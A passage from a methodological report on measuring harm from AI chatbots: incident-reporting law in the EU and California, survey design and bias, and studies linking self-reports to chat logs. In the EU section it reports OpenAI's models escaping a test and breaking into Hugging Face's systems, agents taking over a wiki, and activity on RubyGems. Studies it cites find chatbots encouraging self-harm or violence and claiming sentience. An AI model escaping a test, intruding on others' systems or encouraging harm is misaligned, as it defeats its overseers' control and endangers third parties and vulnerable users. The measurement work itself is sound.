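The combined estimate misses 60% of the cases because the publicised ones create a large overlap, which makes both lists look nearly complete. Estimating publicised and unpublicised cases separately gives the right total, although the estimate for unpublicised cases depends on only nine matches and would be very uncertain in practice. Differences in severity cause the same error, since severe cases are more likely to be on both lists.

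Missed duplicates inflate the estimate. If different spellings or missing names hid ten of the 30 matches in the first example, the estimate would be 1,500. No version of the method can count harm that nobody noticed or connected with AI, because such cases cannot appear on either list. Capture-recapture could at best recover the 2,000 attributed harms in the table of reporting steps, not the original 10,000.

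Existing lists of AI harm are poorly suited to this method because support groups, journalists and researchers refer people to one another, as the recruitment by Moore and colleagues shows. A third list would let researchers partly check how strongly the others are linked.

### Legal duties to collect and report

#### The EU

The AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Commission can fine these providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover (Hennis, 2026, *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*).

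Providers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to comply. Its text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, gives examples of monitoring methods, including collecting user feedback, offering anonymous reporting channels and analysing logs in ways that protect privacy. Signatories must consider these examples but don't have to use them all. They also commit to reviewing media reports and incident databases, and to telling users and third parties about any direct channels for reporting serious incidents.

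The Code's deadline for a first report depends on the harm:

- Two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- Ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to physical or mental health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights

The deadline starts when the company learns that its model was involved, so it never starts for a harm that nobody notices or attributes to the model. Neither Dana's quarrel with her brother nor a gradual loss of trust in personal messages would be serious enough to report.

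Which incidents count as serious is already in dispute. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into part of Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI reported this to the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI was required to report it, but that future incidents may fall outside the duty. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*, the Commission confirmed in September that OpenAI had filed no formal report about its agents' activity on RubyGems, a software registry. Independent security researchers had revealed that activity. OpenAI says the agents did harmless tasks there and that it could not confirm claims that they looked for exploitable security flaws.

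In a third case, OpenAI's agents took over a German-language wiki. Hennis writes that the Commission confirmed receiving a report about it, but Euractiv writes that OpenAI did not report it. The reports are confidential, so outsiders can't easily check whether one exists.

Article 73 of the AI Act separately requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report serious incidents to national authorities within two to 15 days (Jones Walker, 2025). Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date, but a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. The amendments took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The new date for systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses is 2 December 2027, according to AKOS's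 *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*.

According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Article 73 is in another chapter, so its date may not have changed. However, the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are postponed, so the Article 73 reporting duty will probably have little practical effect until those rules apply.

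#### California

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most powerful AI models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The deadline for imminent threats is 24 hours, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Members of the public can also report incidents. The law mainly addresses catastrophic risks, those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and critics told CalMatters (2025) that it leaves out disinformation and discrimination. According to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, the reports are exempt from public-records requests, and the state will publish only an annual anonymised summary.

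The California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025), which the governor approved on 13 October 2025, covers companion chatbots and is closer to the harms that users complain about. From 1 July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on how they respond to users' suicidal thoughts and how often they referred users to crisis services. The number of referrals will be hard to interpret, because it could rise when more users are in distress or when the operator gets better at detecting distress. Operators must use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts, but *New Laws 2026* notes that the law gives no guidance on which methods are suitable. Different companies' figures may therefore not be comparable.

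### Finding unknown and severe harms

Reports are most valuable for discovering kinds of harm that nobody has thought to measure. Østergaard warned in a 2023 editorial that chatbots could worsen delusions, but he based this on what he called a gut feeling. According to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, he then received many messages from users, and especially relatives, that supported his concern. The search of Danish patients' notes came afterwards. A company that used only fixed labels might have had no category for these conversations.

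Reports also include people who are missing from the logs that companies study. The girl in Aquilina's case report was 13, so OpenAI's published usage studies would have excluded her if she had used ChatGPT and given her real age. Her parents were the ones who told the doctors about the chatbot.

Severe cases are usually over-represented in reports, which helps investigators find them. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 harms in the first example were severe and each of these had a 20% chance of producing a recorded report, compared with 1% for the others. Investigators would expect 20 severe cases among 119 reports, whereas a random sample of 119 harms would contain about one. But severe cases would make up 17% of reports and only 1% of all harms, so someone who used the reports to estimate the share of severe harm would overestimate it by a factor of about 17.

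A single well-documented case can justify an immediate fix, such as stopping a chatbot from advising people to quit their medication, even if nobody knows how often it gives that advice. But a single case can't show that the chatbot caused an illness. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of patients' use of language models, concludes that case reports can suggest how chatbots might worsen psychosis but cannot establish that they do.

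Drug regulators look for warning signs by comparing the share of reports that mention a particular problem, rather than the number of reports. If 12 of 100 reports about one chatbot mention delusions, compared with 30 of 1,000 about all others, the share is four times as high (12% against 3%). This *proportional reporting ratio* stays the same if publicity doubles every kind of report about the first chatbot. But publicity about that chatbot and delusions in particular would raise the ratio, so a high ratio is a reason to investigate, not proof that the chatbot is more dangerous.

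*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* reports a case in which the chatbot was one of several factors. It recommends that clinicians consider asking patients which models they use, how often, and how this affects their work and relationships. If clinicians asked every patient, their notes would no longer depend on who happened to mention a chatbot, although patients could still forget or conceal their use.

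## Asking users about harm in surveys and interviews

Complaints come from people who have already decided that an AI system harmed them. Survey researchers ask a chosen group of people the same questions, and most of those people have nothing to report, so the researchers can estimate how common a harm is as well as collect cases. But when a harm is rare, small faults in the sample or the wording can produce more reports of harm than the harm itself does.

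### Probability panels and opt-in panels

Organisers build a *probability panel* by picking people at random from a nearly complete list, such as a list of all the addresses in a country. People join an *opt-in panel* on their own initiative, usually to earn money.

For *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February through a probability panel run by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. Pew recruits by post from an address file that covers 90% to 98% of the population. In each household it invites the adult with the next birthday, so the person keenest on surveys can't volunteer instead. Interviewers phoned 189 respondents, and the rest answered online. Pew then weighted the answers to match national figures on age, education, race, party, religion and frequency of internet use, among other things.

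Of the panel members Pew invited to this survey, 87% answered. But only 12% of people had responded to the original recruitment surveys, 74% of those agreed to join the panel, and 40% of those were still active. Multiplied together, these four rates give a cumulative response rate of 3%. Weighting corrects for the characteristics that Pew measured, but if people in a crisis tend to ignore letters from pollsters, neither the weighting nor the published margin of error of 1.6 percentage points would account for that. The survey also excludes people living in institutions, who could include some of the most seriously harmed.

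Opt-in panels are cheaper but can be much less accurate. For *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025 through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. The sample matched the UK population on age, gender and region, and about 68% used a chatbot at least weekly. In an overlapping period, the UK government's science and technology department, DSIT (2026), surveyed 30,698 people at random addresses and found that 59% had used generative AI in the past three months. Weekly use can't be more common than use in the past three months, so at least one sample is badly off, probably the opt-in one. Of the people in the opt-in sample, 59% had a degree and 89% rated their digital skills as good or very good. DSIT sent paper questionnaires to some households, which brought in 3,600 of its original 32,175 responses.

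Random selection doesn't guarantee enough people from small groups. *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), a UK survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, aimed for at least 380 Black respondents. The researchers compared nine survey providers and chose the best, whose panel had 353 Black members. They invited all 353, and 198 took part.

### Light users, former users and non-users

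Unlike a sample of conversations, a survey counts light and heavy users equally. It can also include people who have stopped using chatbots, but only if the questionnaire separates them from people who never used them.

Gottfried and colleagues asked, "Do you ever use an artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot?" and 49% said yes. Someone who quit last year because a chatbot had hurt her would truthfully answer no. The researchers then asked only current users whether chatbots helped or hurt them. They gave non-users five possible reasons for not using chatbots, including lack of interest and worries about privacy, but a bad experience was not among them. These choices are reasonable in a study of use, but they could hide a lot of the harm in a study meant to measure it.

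Suppose 5,000 adults use chatbots and another 1,000 have stopped. Chatbots have harmed 2% of the current users and 10% of the former users, which is 100 people in each group. A survey of current users would miss half of the people harmed and find a rate of 2%, while the rate among everyone who has ever used a chatbot is 3.3%.

Non-users such as Dana's brother belong in the sample too. He could report that a relative sent him a cruel message, though he might not know that a chatbot wrote it.

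If a sample contains too many regular users, the researcher can weight it to match a better survey's figures on use. An invented example:

| Group | Share of sample | Share of population | Weight | Harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular users | 70% | 40% | 0.57 | 3% |
| Light or former users | 20% | 25% | 1.25 | 2% |
| Non-users | 10% | 35% | 3.5 | 1% |

The unweighted rate of harm is 2.6% and the weighted rate is about 2.1%. In a sample of 1,000, the 1% rate among non-users would come from a single person with a weight of 3.5, so one mistaken answer would noticeably change the result. The method also assumes that light users who answer surveys for money resemble other light users.

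Even the population shares are uncertain, because surveys define users differently. In May 2026, *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) found that 65% of US adults had used a large language model in the past week, while only 49% had told Pew three months earlier that they ever used a chatbot. Some of the difference may come from people counting AI summaries in search results, which 60% of Pew's respondents said they read. HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds* describes a Quinnipiac University poll in which only 27% had never used AI. If 3% of adults had suffered some harm as users, the rate per user would be 6.1% on Pew's definition and 4.6% on Rainie and Anderson's.

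### What national surveys have asked about harm

Pew's question about effects allows for both good and bad ones. These are the answers from current users:

| Effect of using chatbots on | Helps | Neither | Hurts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity | 61% | 29% | 9% |
| How informed they are | 58% | 32% | 10% |
| Creativity | 43% | 35% | 22% |
| Happiness | 16% | 74% | 9% |
| Relationships with other people | 13% | 72% | 15% |

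Relationships are the only item on which more users reported harm than help, and the gap is small enough that it could be due to chance. Still, the 15% of users who reported harm make up about 7% of all adults, which is a very large number of people. The question doesn't specify an event, period or level of severity, so "hurts a little" could describe a ruined friendship or a few evenings spent chatting to a machine.

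The Ada Lovelace Institute survey included more direct questions about harm. Between October and November 2024, 3,513 people reported how often they had experienced four kinds of online harm that AI might have helped to produce: false information, deepfakes, scams and other financial fraud, and material that encouraged hatred, abuse or violence. Of these people, 67% had experienced at least one of the harms a few times, and 39% many times. False information was the most common, at 61%.

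The sample is good, but the survey measured exposure more than harm. Among people aged 18 to 24, 85% had encountered deepfakes, but most presumably saw a fake video of someone else and kept scrolling. For each of the four kinds, at least 20% of respondents were unsure whether AI was involved. Men reported more exposure than women, and the report suggests that some women may avoid these harms by posting less online. In that case, the lower rate among women would partly reflect a loss they had already suffered by posting less.

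A more recent UK figure is easier to misread. According to Advanced Television's *Research* (2026), the price-comparison service Uswitch found that 23% of AI users, or over 5 million people, had suffered "a real problem" because of incorrect chatbot advice. The percentage and the total seem inconsistent. The article equates 18% of UK adults with nearly 10 million people, which implies about 55 million adults. If 59% of them use AI, as DSIT found, 23% of users would be about 7.5 million. If the 23% applies only to the 43% of adults who had asked a chatbot for personal advice, the total would be 5.4 million, which is consistent with the article's figure.

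The problems also vary in seriousness. Embarrassment was the most common, at 30%, followed by financial loss (25%), health scares (24%) and damaged relationships (21%). Some of these percentages exceed the 23% of users who had a problem, so they must be shares of that group. About 5% of all these users would then have had a relationship damaged by bad advice. That figure is more useful than the headline 23%, though it still depends on each person being right about the cause.

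Survey answers about harm to other people are evidence of public opinion and shouldn't be used to estimate how common that harm is. In a later Pew survey, 39% of US adults said that chatbots do more to hurt than help people who use them for loneliness, and 19% said the opposite (Becker's Behavioral Health's *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support*). Many of those respondents may never have used a chatbot for that purpose or met anyone who had.

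### Memory and embarrassment

People forget events and also remember old ones as more recent than they were, which survey researchers call *telescoping*. If 1% of people are harmed each year, and respondents asked about the past 12 months also include all harms from the six months before, the survey's estimate will be 1.5%.

Precise questions reduce these errors. In *Polling the Public on AI Usage*, a questionnaire from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, respondents tick the services they have used in the past seven days, with an option for none. They then estimate how many messages they sent, counting a reply within the same conversation as a second message. Seven days is long enough for a question about use but too short for rare harms. If a harm affects 1% of people a year, only about one person in 5,000 would have anything to report from the past week. A survey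 about harm needs a longer period, preferably one that starts at a date people remember, such as New Year.

*Social desirability bias* is the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. Some uses of AI are embarrassing. Rainie and Anderson found that 51% of users felt at least some of the time that they were being lazy or taking shortcuts, and 39% felt at times that they were cheating. The true shares may be higher, since some users may not have admitted these feelings. Someone who let a chatbot write a message to a grieving friend may prefer not to tell an interviewer, so sensitive questions work better on a screen or on paper than over the phone.

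Researchers can also hide individual answers with a *list experiment*. Half of the respondents see four harmless statements and say how many are true of them, without saying which. The other half see the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "A chatbot talked me into something I regret". The difference between the two groups' average counts is an estimate of the share of people for whom the sensitive statement is true. This privacy makes the estimate much less precise. With 2,000 people in each half and a typical spread of answers, the margin of error is about six percentage points, so the method can't measure a harm that affects 1% of people.

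### Unnoticed harm and mistaken blame

People can't report a harm they haven't noticed, however the question is worded, and this is a bigger problem for some AI systems than for others. The Ada Lovelace Institute survey found that only 18% of UK adults had heard of AI being used to assess eligibility for welfare benefits. The researchers asked about personal experience only for chatbots, because people would probably find it hard to say whether they had experienced systems such as those that assess loans. Someone who wrongly loses a benefit without knowing that software was involved won't report the loss in a survey about AI harm.

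Users can also make the opposite error and blame AI for something that would have happened anyway. Dana and her brother were already quarrelling, and he might have stopped speaking to her whatever she sent. To check for this, a researcher can ask both users and non-users about the outcome before mentioning AI. Suppose 8% of users say that a chatbot damaged a family relationship. If 10% of users and 9% of non-users have fallen out with a relative in the past year, the 8% looks far too high. This comparison gives the researcher a reason to doubt what people say about causes, but it isn't conclusive, since people with troubled families may be more likely to use a chatbot, or less likely if they are older and rarely go online.

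### How wording changes the answer

A leading question pushes respondents towards one answer. "Has a chatbot ever given you bad advice that caused a problem?" invites people to search their memories for an example. "Has using a chatbot made this better, made it worse, or made no difference?" is more neutral, especially if the order of the answers varies between respondents, as it did in Pew's survey.

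Leaving out a middle option can also inflate concern. Rainie and Anderson had respondents choose between two statements about AI's effect on purpose and meaning in life, and 64% chose the pessimistic one and 36% the optimistic one. When Gottfried and colleagues asked about AI's impact on society over the next 20 years, 40% expected a negative impact, 16% a positive one, and 31% an equally positive and negative one, while 13% weren't sure. The two surveys covered different subjects, but a forced choice would have pushed the last two groups, 44% of respondents, to one side or the other.

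Small changes in wording may help explain large differences between survey results. Pew found that 20% of chatbot users, or 10% of adults, used chatbots "for emotional support or advice". In a George Mason University survey of 507 adults, 53.6% used them to help manage stress, anxiety or other mental health needs, according to OPEN MINDS's *More Than Half Of Survey Respondents Use AI To Help Manage Stress*. Sampling error in a survey of that size is about four percentage points, too small to explain the gap. Looking up breathing exercises counts as managing stress but perhaps not as emotional support, so the broader phrase probably accounts for part of the difference, and differences between the samples may account for the rest.

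### Careless answers to questions about rare harms

Some respondents click through a questionnaire without reading it. This hardly matters for a question that half the population answers yes to, but it can ruin a question about a rare harm.

Suppose a survey asks 10,000 people whether a chatbot has caused them serious harm. The true rate is 0.5%, and all 50 people who were harmed answer yes. If 1% of the other 9,950 tick yes carelessly (equivalent to a classifier with 99% specificity), they add about 100 more. The measured rate is then 1.5%, and two thirds of the yes answers are false.

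| Situation | Correct yes | False yes | Reported rate | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone harmed says so | 50 | 100 | 1.5% | 67% |
| Checks remove half the careless answers | 50 | 50 | 1.0% | 50% |
| Half of those harmed don't say so | 25 | 100 | 1.2% | 80% |
| Nobody was harmed | 0 | 100 | 1.0% | 100% |

The reported rate stays between 1.0% and 1.5% in all four rows, although the number of real cases ranges from 50 to none. Careless answers can also create false differences between groups. If the true rate is 0.5% in both groups, but 2% of young people and 0.5% of older people tick yes carelessly, young people will appear to be harmed two and a half times as often as older people.

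Survey organisations remove some careless respondents, but their checks differ. Pew looked for people who left many questions blank or always chose the first or last answer, and removed seven. DSIT removed 1,477 responses, or 4.6% of the total. A person who ticks boxes at random would pass Pew's checks as described.

A decoy question can measure how often respondents tick boxes carelessly. Epoch AI's list of chatbots includes "Clarity by Axiom AI", which seems to be invented, as it is the only named service on the list without a link to its website. If 1% of respondents claim to have used a product that doesn't exist, a reported harm rate of 1.5% deserves little confidence. Subtracting the decoy rate from the harm rate gives a rough correction, but people may tick some boxes more carelessly than others.

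For serious harms, it is better to follow up the positive answers. In the first row of the table, only 150 people said yes. A researcher could ask each of them what happened, when, and what the chatbot wrote, then read all the descriptions. A careless respondent will usually leave the box empty or write something irrelevant. Some people with real cases won't want to describe them, so the researcher should report how many positive answers the follow-up confirmed, contradicted or left unexplained.

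### Reported use and recorded use

Survey answers about how much people use AI are the easiest to compare with records. *Most people rarely use AI* (Dolan, 2025) describes two studies led by Emily McKinley of the University of California, Davis, in which 499 students and 455 members of the public shared up to 90 days of browsing history. Visits to AI websites made up about 1% of the students' browsing and 0.44% of the public's. A small number of students accounted for most of the student visits.

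The researchers also asked the members of the public how often they used AI. Their answers correlated only moderately with the records. Psychologists often call correlations of around 0.3 moderate, and at that level the answers would account for roughly 9% of the variation in recorded use. Faulty memory may not be the only reason for the mismatch, because the records covered only the Chrome browser and left out mobile apps. Someone who used ChatGPT on their phone every day could have answered correctly and still appeared to exaggerate.

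Self-reports of technology use were already a problem before chatbots. In 2021, Parry and colleagues published a meta-analysis, a statistical combination of earlier studies, that compared self-reported and logged use of phones, social media and other digital media. Across 106 comparisons, the two were only moderately related, with a correlation of about 0.38 for the amount of use. Questionnaires about "problematic" use correlated even more weakly with the logs. Those questionnaires could still be accurate, because two people can spend the same time online and only one may suffer for it.

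Voncken's (2025) master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use*, is more favourable to surveys. It compared survey answers with donated ChatGPT histories at the group level, without linking individuals across the two. The surveys gave a workable picture of how much people used ChatGPT. The logs added detail about what they used it for and how, including short, repeated or technical exchanges that surveys easily miss.

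These findings are compatible, because individual errors can cancel out in a group. If one person uses a chatbot for two hours a week, another uses it for six, and both report four, the average is right even though both answers are wrong. A survey can therefore be good enough to estimate a country's total use but poor at identifying its heaviest users.

Errors in self-reported use can distort any study of whether heavy use goes with harm. If recorded use had a correlation of 0.3 with distress and 0.38 with self-reported use, a survey would show a correlation of only about 0.11 between self-reported use and distress, assuming the errors are unrelated to distress. If unhappy people tend to overestimate their use, the survey could exaggerate the link instead.

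### What developers believed about their own speed

METR, a US non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found a more striking gap between what programmers believed about AI's effect on their work and what was measured. In early 2025, it asked 16 experienced open-source programmers to list a total of 246 tasks from their own projects, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The programmers predicted the effect of AI beforehand, recorded their screens as they worked, and afterwards estimated how much time AI had saved.

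Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). On average, the programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, misjudging the effect by 40 percentage points. They were experts doing familiar work, and they gave their estimates soon after finishing. A survey question about whether a year of talking to a chatbot has been good for someone's marriage is much harder to answer.

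The result doesn't show that AI slows programmers down today. METR (2026) ran a follow-up experiment from August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial. Those ten took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new recruits took 4% less, though both confidence intervals included zero. METR thinks the real gains were larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% said they had withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably also discouraged people from taking part. A randomised experiment can suffer from selection bias when people won't accept one of the conditions. An experiment on emotional dependence would have the same problem if the most attached users refused to give up their chatbot for a month.

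Question wording changes estimates of benefit as well as harm. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, who reported a median threefold increase in speed from AI. The same workers put the increase in the value of their work at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR suggests that AI leads people to do extra tasks that are quick but not very important.

Answers to the different questions were moderately consistent, but this does not show that they were accurate. METR examined seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more measures of value. Public examples of the work were available for two of them, and METR was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. They may have been better calibrated, or they may only have learned which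 answer to expect.

Logs alone don't settle such questions. METR (2026) also used a model to estimate how long the work in 5,305 coding transcripts would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings for seven staff members ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times, which METR treats as a soft upper limit on the true gain. The transcripts record what happened, but a person or a model still has to guess what would have happened without AI. Survey questions about harm are more reliable when respondents don't have to make that guess. For example, respondents can answer "Did you send a message that you later regretted?" by recalling an event, but to answer "Has AI harmed your relationships?" they have to imagine how their relationships would have gone without AI.

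### Interviews conducted by Claude

Interviews can bring out details that a questionnaire's fixed questions don't cover, but human interviewers are expensive. Anthropic Interviewer is a version of Claude that conducts interviews, asking follow-up questions according to a plan. In December 2025, Anthropic published results from 1,250 interviews with professionals it had recruited through sites for paid online work: 1,000 from a broad range of jobs, 125 scientists and 125 people in creative work. In another round that month, it interviewed about 81,000 Claude users.

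The professionals' accounts differed from Claude's usage data. In the interviews, 65% described AI mainly as something they worked with and 35% as something that did tasks for them. In Anthropic's analysis of Claude conversations, the split was almost even, at 47% and 49%. The professionals may have differed from Claude's users. They may have rewritten the AI's drafts after the chat ended, which would make their description accurate and the log incomplete. Or they may have preferred to describe themselves as being in charge. The figures don't show which explanation is right, and only the last would be an error of self-report.

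Recruiting people inside the product brings back the sampling problem. According to Anthropic's help page for sessions since March 2026, the tool runs on Claude's Free, Pro and Max plans but not on its commercial products. It can therefore reach many people, but not Dana's brother or those who stopped using Claude after a bad experience.

It is unclear whether people are candid when the company's own model interviews them. Survey evidence suggests they may be. In the Uswitch survey, 17% of UK adults said they had told an AI something they had never told another person, and 18% gave the lack of judgement as a reason for confiding in one (Advanced Television). But they chose to confide, often in what felt like private, whereas an interview is a request from a company.

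Participants also have practical reasons for caution. Anthropic collects account data along with the answers, staff who need the responses can read them, and its safety team may review sessions that its systems flag. Someone who had used Claude to harass an ex-partner would therefore have good reason not to admit it. Users who like Claude may be reluctant to criticise it when they are speaking to it, while angry users may decline the invitation or accept it to complain.

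The AI interviewer can introduce its own errors. If a participant says that Claude ruined a friendship and the model sympathizes and asks for more, the participant may overstate the harm. A model that changes the subject would have the opposite effect. Because one model conducts every interview, the same habit could bias thousands of answers in the same direction, whereas the habits of many human interviewers would partly cancel out.

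To measure these effects, researchers could randomly assign participants to Claude, another company's model, a human interviewer or a plain online form, and vary whether the introduction names Anthropic or a university. If 6% reported a harm when the introduction named the university and 3% when it named Anthropic, with everything else the same, the named sponsor would be affecting the answers. The higher figure wouldn't necessarily be accurate, but the company's own figure would need a caveat about this effect.

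### What only self-reports can contain

Despite these errors, self-reports are the only source of evidence on much of what matters about harm. A chat log may show that a user was upset during a conversation, but usually not whether she lay awake afterwards, regretted the conversation a month later or cancelled her wedding because of it.

Self-reports also include benefits that logs miss, and an estimate of overall harm needs to count them. In the Uswitch survey, 21% of users said they had opened up more to friends and family since turning to AI, and 16% said they had opened up less. Someone who read only what users confided to the chatbot could easily conclude that it had replaced their friends.

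For a harm like Dana's, a short set of questions would avoid many of the errors described here. A researcher could ask a random sample of adults whether, since New Year, they had sent anyone a personal message that a chatbot wrote. Those who had would say whether they would send the latest one again and what happened after they sent it. Everyone would answer the same two questions about the last difficult message they wrote themselves, to show how much regret is normal. The researcher could then ask everyone whether they had received a message that damaged a relationship, and only afterwards whether they thought AI had written it. With participants' permission, a further study could link their answers to their chats. Dana's brother would have no chat to contribute, but he could still answer the question about the message he received.

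## Linking what people report to their own logs

With Dana's permission, a researcher could compare her survey answers with her conversations and use each to correct the other. If she first asked the chatbot for a draft a week after her brother had stopped answering her calls, the chatbot did not cause him to stop, even if she now believes it did.

### Reports compared with logs

In an invented example, 2,000 chatbot users answer a survey about harm and share their logs for the same period. A classifier then checks the logs for signs of harm.

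| | Signs of harm in the log | No signs in the log |
|---|---|---|
| User reports harm | 20 people: the log supports the report | 30 people: mistaken blame, or harm that left no trace in the chats |
| User reports no harm | 60 people: unnoticed harm, unreported harm or a false alarm | 1,890 people: probably no harm, or harm that both sources missed |

The rate of harm would be 2.5% (50 people) based on the survey alone and 4% (80 people) based on the logs alone, but only 20 people are counted as harmed in both. The researcher reads the logs of the 90 people counted in only one source and interviews them to find out which source is right.

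Of the 30 people who reported harm without any sign of it in the log, 12 had mistakenly blamed the chatbot. Their trouble had started earlier, or the chatbot had advised against what they did. The other 18 were harmed after the conversation ended, had deleted the conversation, or had used a different chatbot.

Of the 60 people whose logs showed signs of harm but who reported none, 25 are false alarms. Another 20 noticed the harm but did not report it in the survey, as Dana would if she told the chatbot that she should never have sent the message and then ticked "no problems". The remaining 15 reported nothing because they still believe something false that the chatbot told them. The corrected total is 20 + 18 + 35, or 73 people. That is close to the 80 from the logs only because the 18 cases the classifier missed happened to offset most of its 25 false alarms.

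Researchers with only one of the two sources cannot make these corrections. Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026), in *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, studied more than 84,000 conversations about money and health from a panel of people paid to share their chats. They treated repeated requests as a sign that the user was struggling with the answers. They call this an indicator, not a measure, since a user may also repeat a request because she wants another version. They could have learned how often that happened by asking users one survey question after the conversation.

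*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) collected 185 survey reports but not the chat logs. Of these reports, 90 came from someone other than the person affected, such as a parent or partner. Without the logs, a relative's account of how the chatbot behaved may depend on what the affected person told them.

### Nineteen people who reported delusions

The Stanford-led study by Moore and colleagues linked reports to logs for some of the most severe cases. Between September 2025 and January 2026, they ran an online survey for people who felt that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically, and asked them to upload their chats. They received other logs through the Human Line Project, a support organisation. The final set contained 391,562 messages from 19 people, an average of more than 20,000 each.

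Five of the researchers read samples of the logs and drafted a list of things to look for. After several rounds of testing, the team had 28 codes, such as "the user expresses suicidal thoughts" and "the chatbot claims to be sentient". A Gemini model then scored every message from 0 to 10 on each applicable code, and the researchers counted scores above a cut-off.

The researchers compared the model's labels with their own on 560 messages. Agreement was 0.566 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement among the human labellers was only slightly higher, at 0.613 on a similar measure, so the difficulty of the judgements accounts for much of the disagreement. Agreement varied between codes, and for messages in which the chatbot misrepresented its own abilities it was only 0.08, barely better than chance. The model's count of those messages is therefore unreliable.

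For the two most sensitive codes, two researchers read every message the model had flagged. They confirmed 69 of 81 messages as suicidal and 82 of 133 as violent. Without this check, the number of violent messages would have been 62% too high.

The main findings were:

- Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and chatbots claimed or implied sentience in 21.2% of theirs.
- Conversations continued for more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, whether the user or the chatbot wrote it.
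- Chatbots discouraged self-harm or referred the user to outside help after 56% of the suicidal messages, and encouraged or enabled self-harm after about 10%.
- Chatbots encouraged violence after a third of the violent messages. The paper also gives this figure as 17%, probably by confusing it with the share in which the chatbot discouraged violence (16.7%).

A survey could hardly have produced these figures, because someone coming out of a delusion is unlikely to remember how a chatbot replied to each of several thousand messages. The logs also cover a person who died by suicide and could not have answered a survey. The study's self-reports are limited, however. Every survey question was optional, only four participants gave their age or gender, and the researchers mostly had no diagnoses or later outcomes.

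Moore and colleagues also excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusions. That makes sense in a study of how delusions develop, but it removes everyone who reported harm that didn't appear in their log, so the study can't show how often people mistakenly blame a chatbot.

### Why the study needs a comparison group

Moore and colleagues chose people because they had been harmed, so their results can suggest how harm develops but not how common it is. As with complaints, more publicity would have brought in more participants even if the amount of harm had stayed the same.

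Even the findings about how harm develops are hard to interpret without logs from similar people who were not harmed. In 18 of the 19 logs, the chatbot claimed to have feelings or be sentient. Suppose the researchers had also collected 100 logs from unharmed people who used chatbots just as heavily. If the chatbot had made such claims in 95 of those logs, the claims would be a normal part of heavy use and would not help to explain the delusions. If it had made them in only 40, the odds of having seen such a claim would be 27 times as high among the harmed users (18 to 1 against 40 to 60), and there would be much more reason to suspect that the claims contributed to the delusions.

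The comparison logs have to be about as long as the participants' logs. If a chatbot claims to have feelings in one of every 2,000 messages, a user who receives 10,000 messages has a 99% chance of seeing such a claim at least once, while a user who receives 100 has a 5% chance. Comparing the 19 participants' logs with the shorter logs of ordinary users would therefore make almost anything a chatbot occasionally writes look dangerous.

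A comparison group would also show which behaviour is unusual. Moore and colleagues found signs of sycophancy in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages, but these signs included summaries of what the user had just said, which good listeners and therapists also give. The share might be nearly as high in conversations that helped people.

Comparing harmed and unharmed users still would not show what caused the harm. People who are becoming ill may seek out long conversations about consciousness, and the chatbot's replies may then make them worse or make no difference. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) uses the term "AI-associated psychosis" because a causal relationship has yet to be established.

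### Donated companion chats

Researchers who survey users first and then ask for their logs can avoid selecting people on the basis of harm. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed chats collected this way from adult users of Replika and Character.AI, two services where people chat with artificial companions and characters.

| Stage | People | Share of those surveyed |
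|---|---|---|
| Answered the survey | 303 | 100% |
| Agreed to share their chats | 167 | 55% |
| Sent more than screenshots | 130 | 43% |
| Had chats that were not purely role-play | 110 | 36% |

Three to five people coded each of the 114 remaining transcripts for 14 behaviours related to emotional overreliance, such as letting the AI judge whether one's feelings are justified, and for 35 kinds of harm. At least one of the behaviours appeared in 63.2% of transcripts, but in only 9.8% of users' messages. Five transcripts contained 61% of the messages with such behaviour.

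Nguyen and colleagues stress that no single behaviour establishes overreliance, so the 63.2% is not the share of users who relied on the AI too much. The most widespread behaviour was treating the AI as a real companion, as when one user asked a character about its life as a spy.

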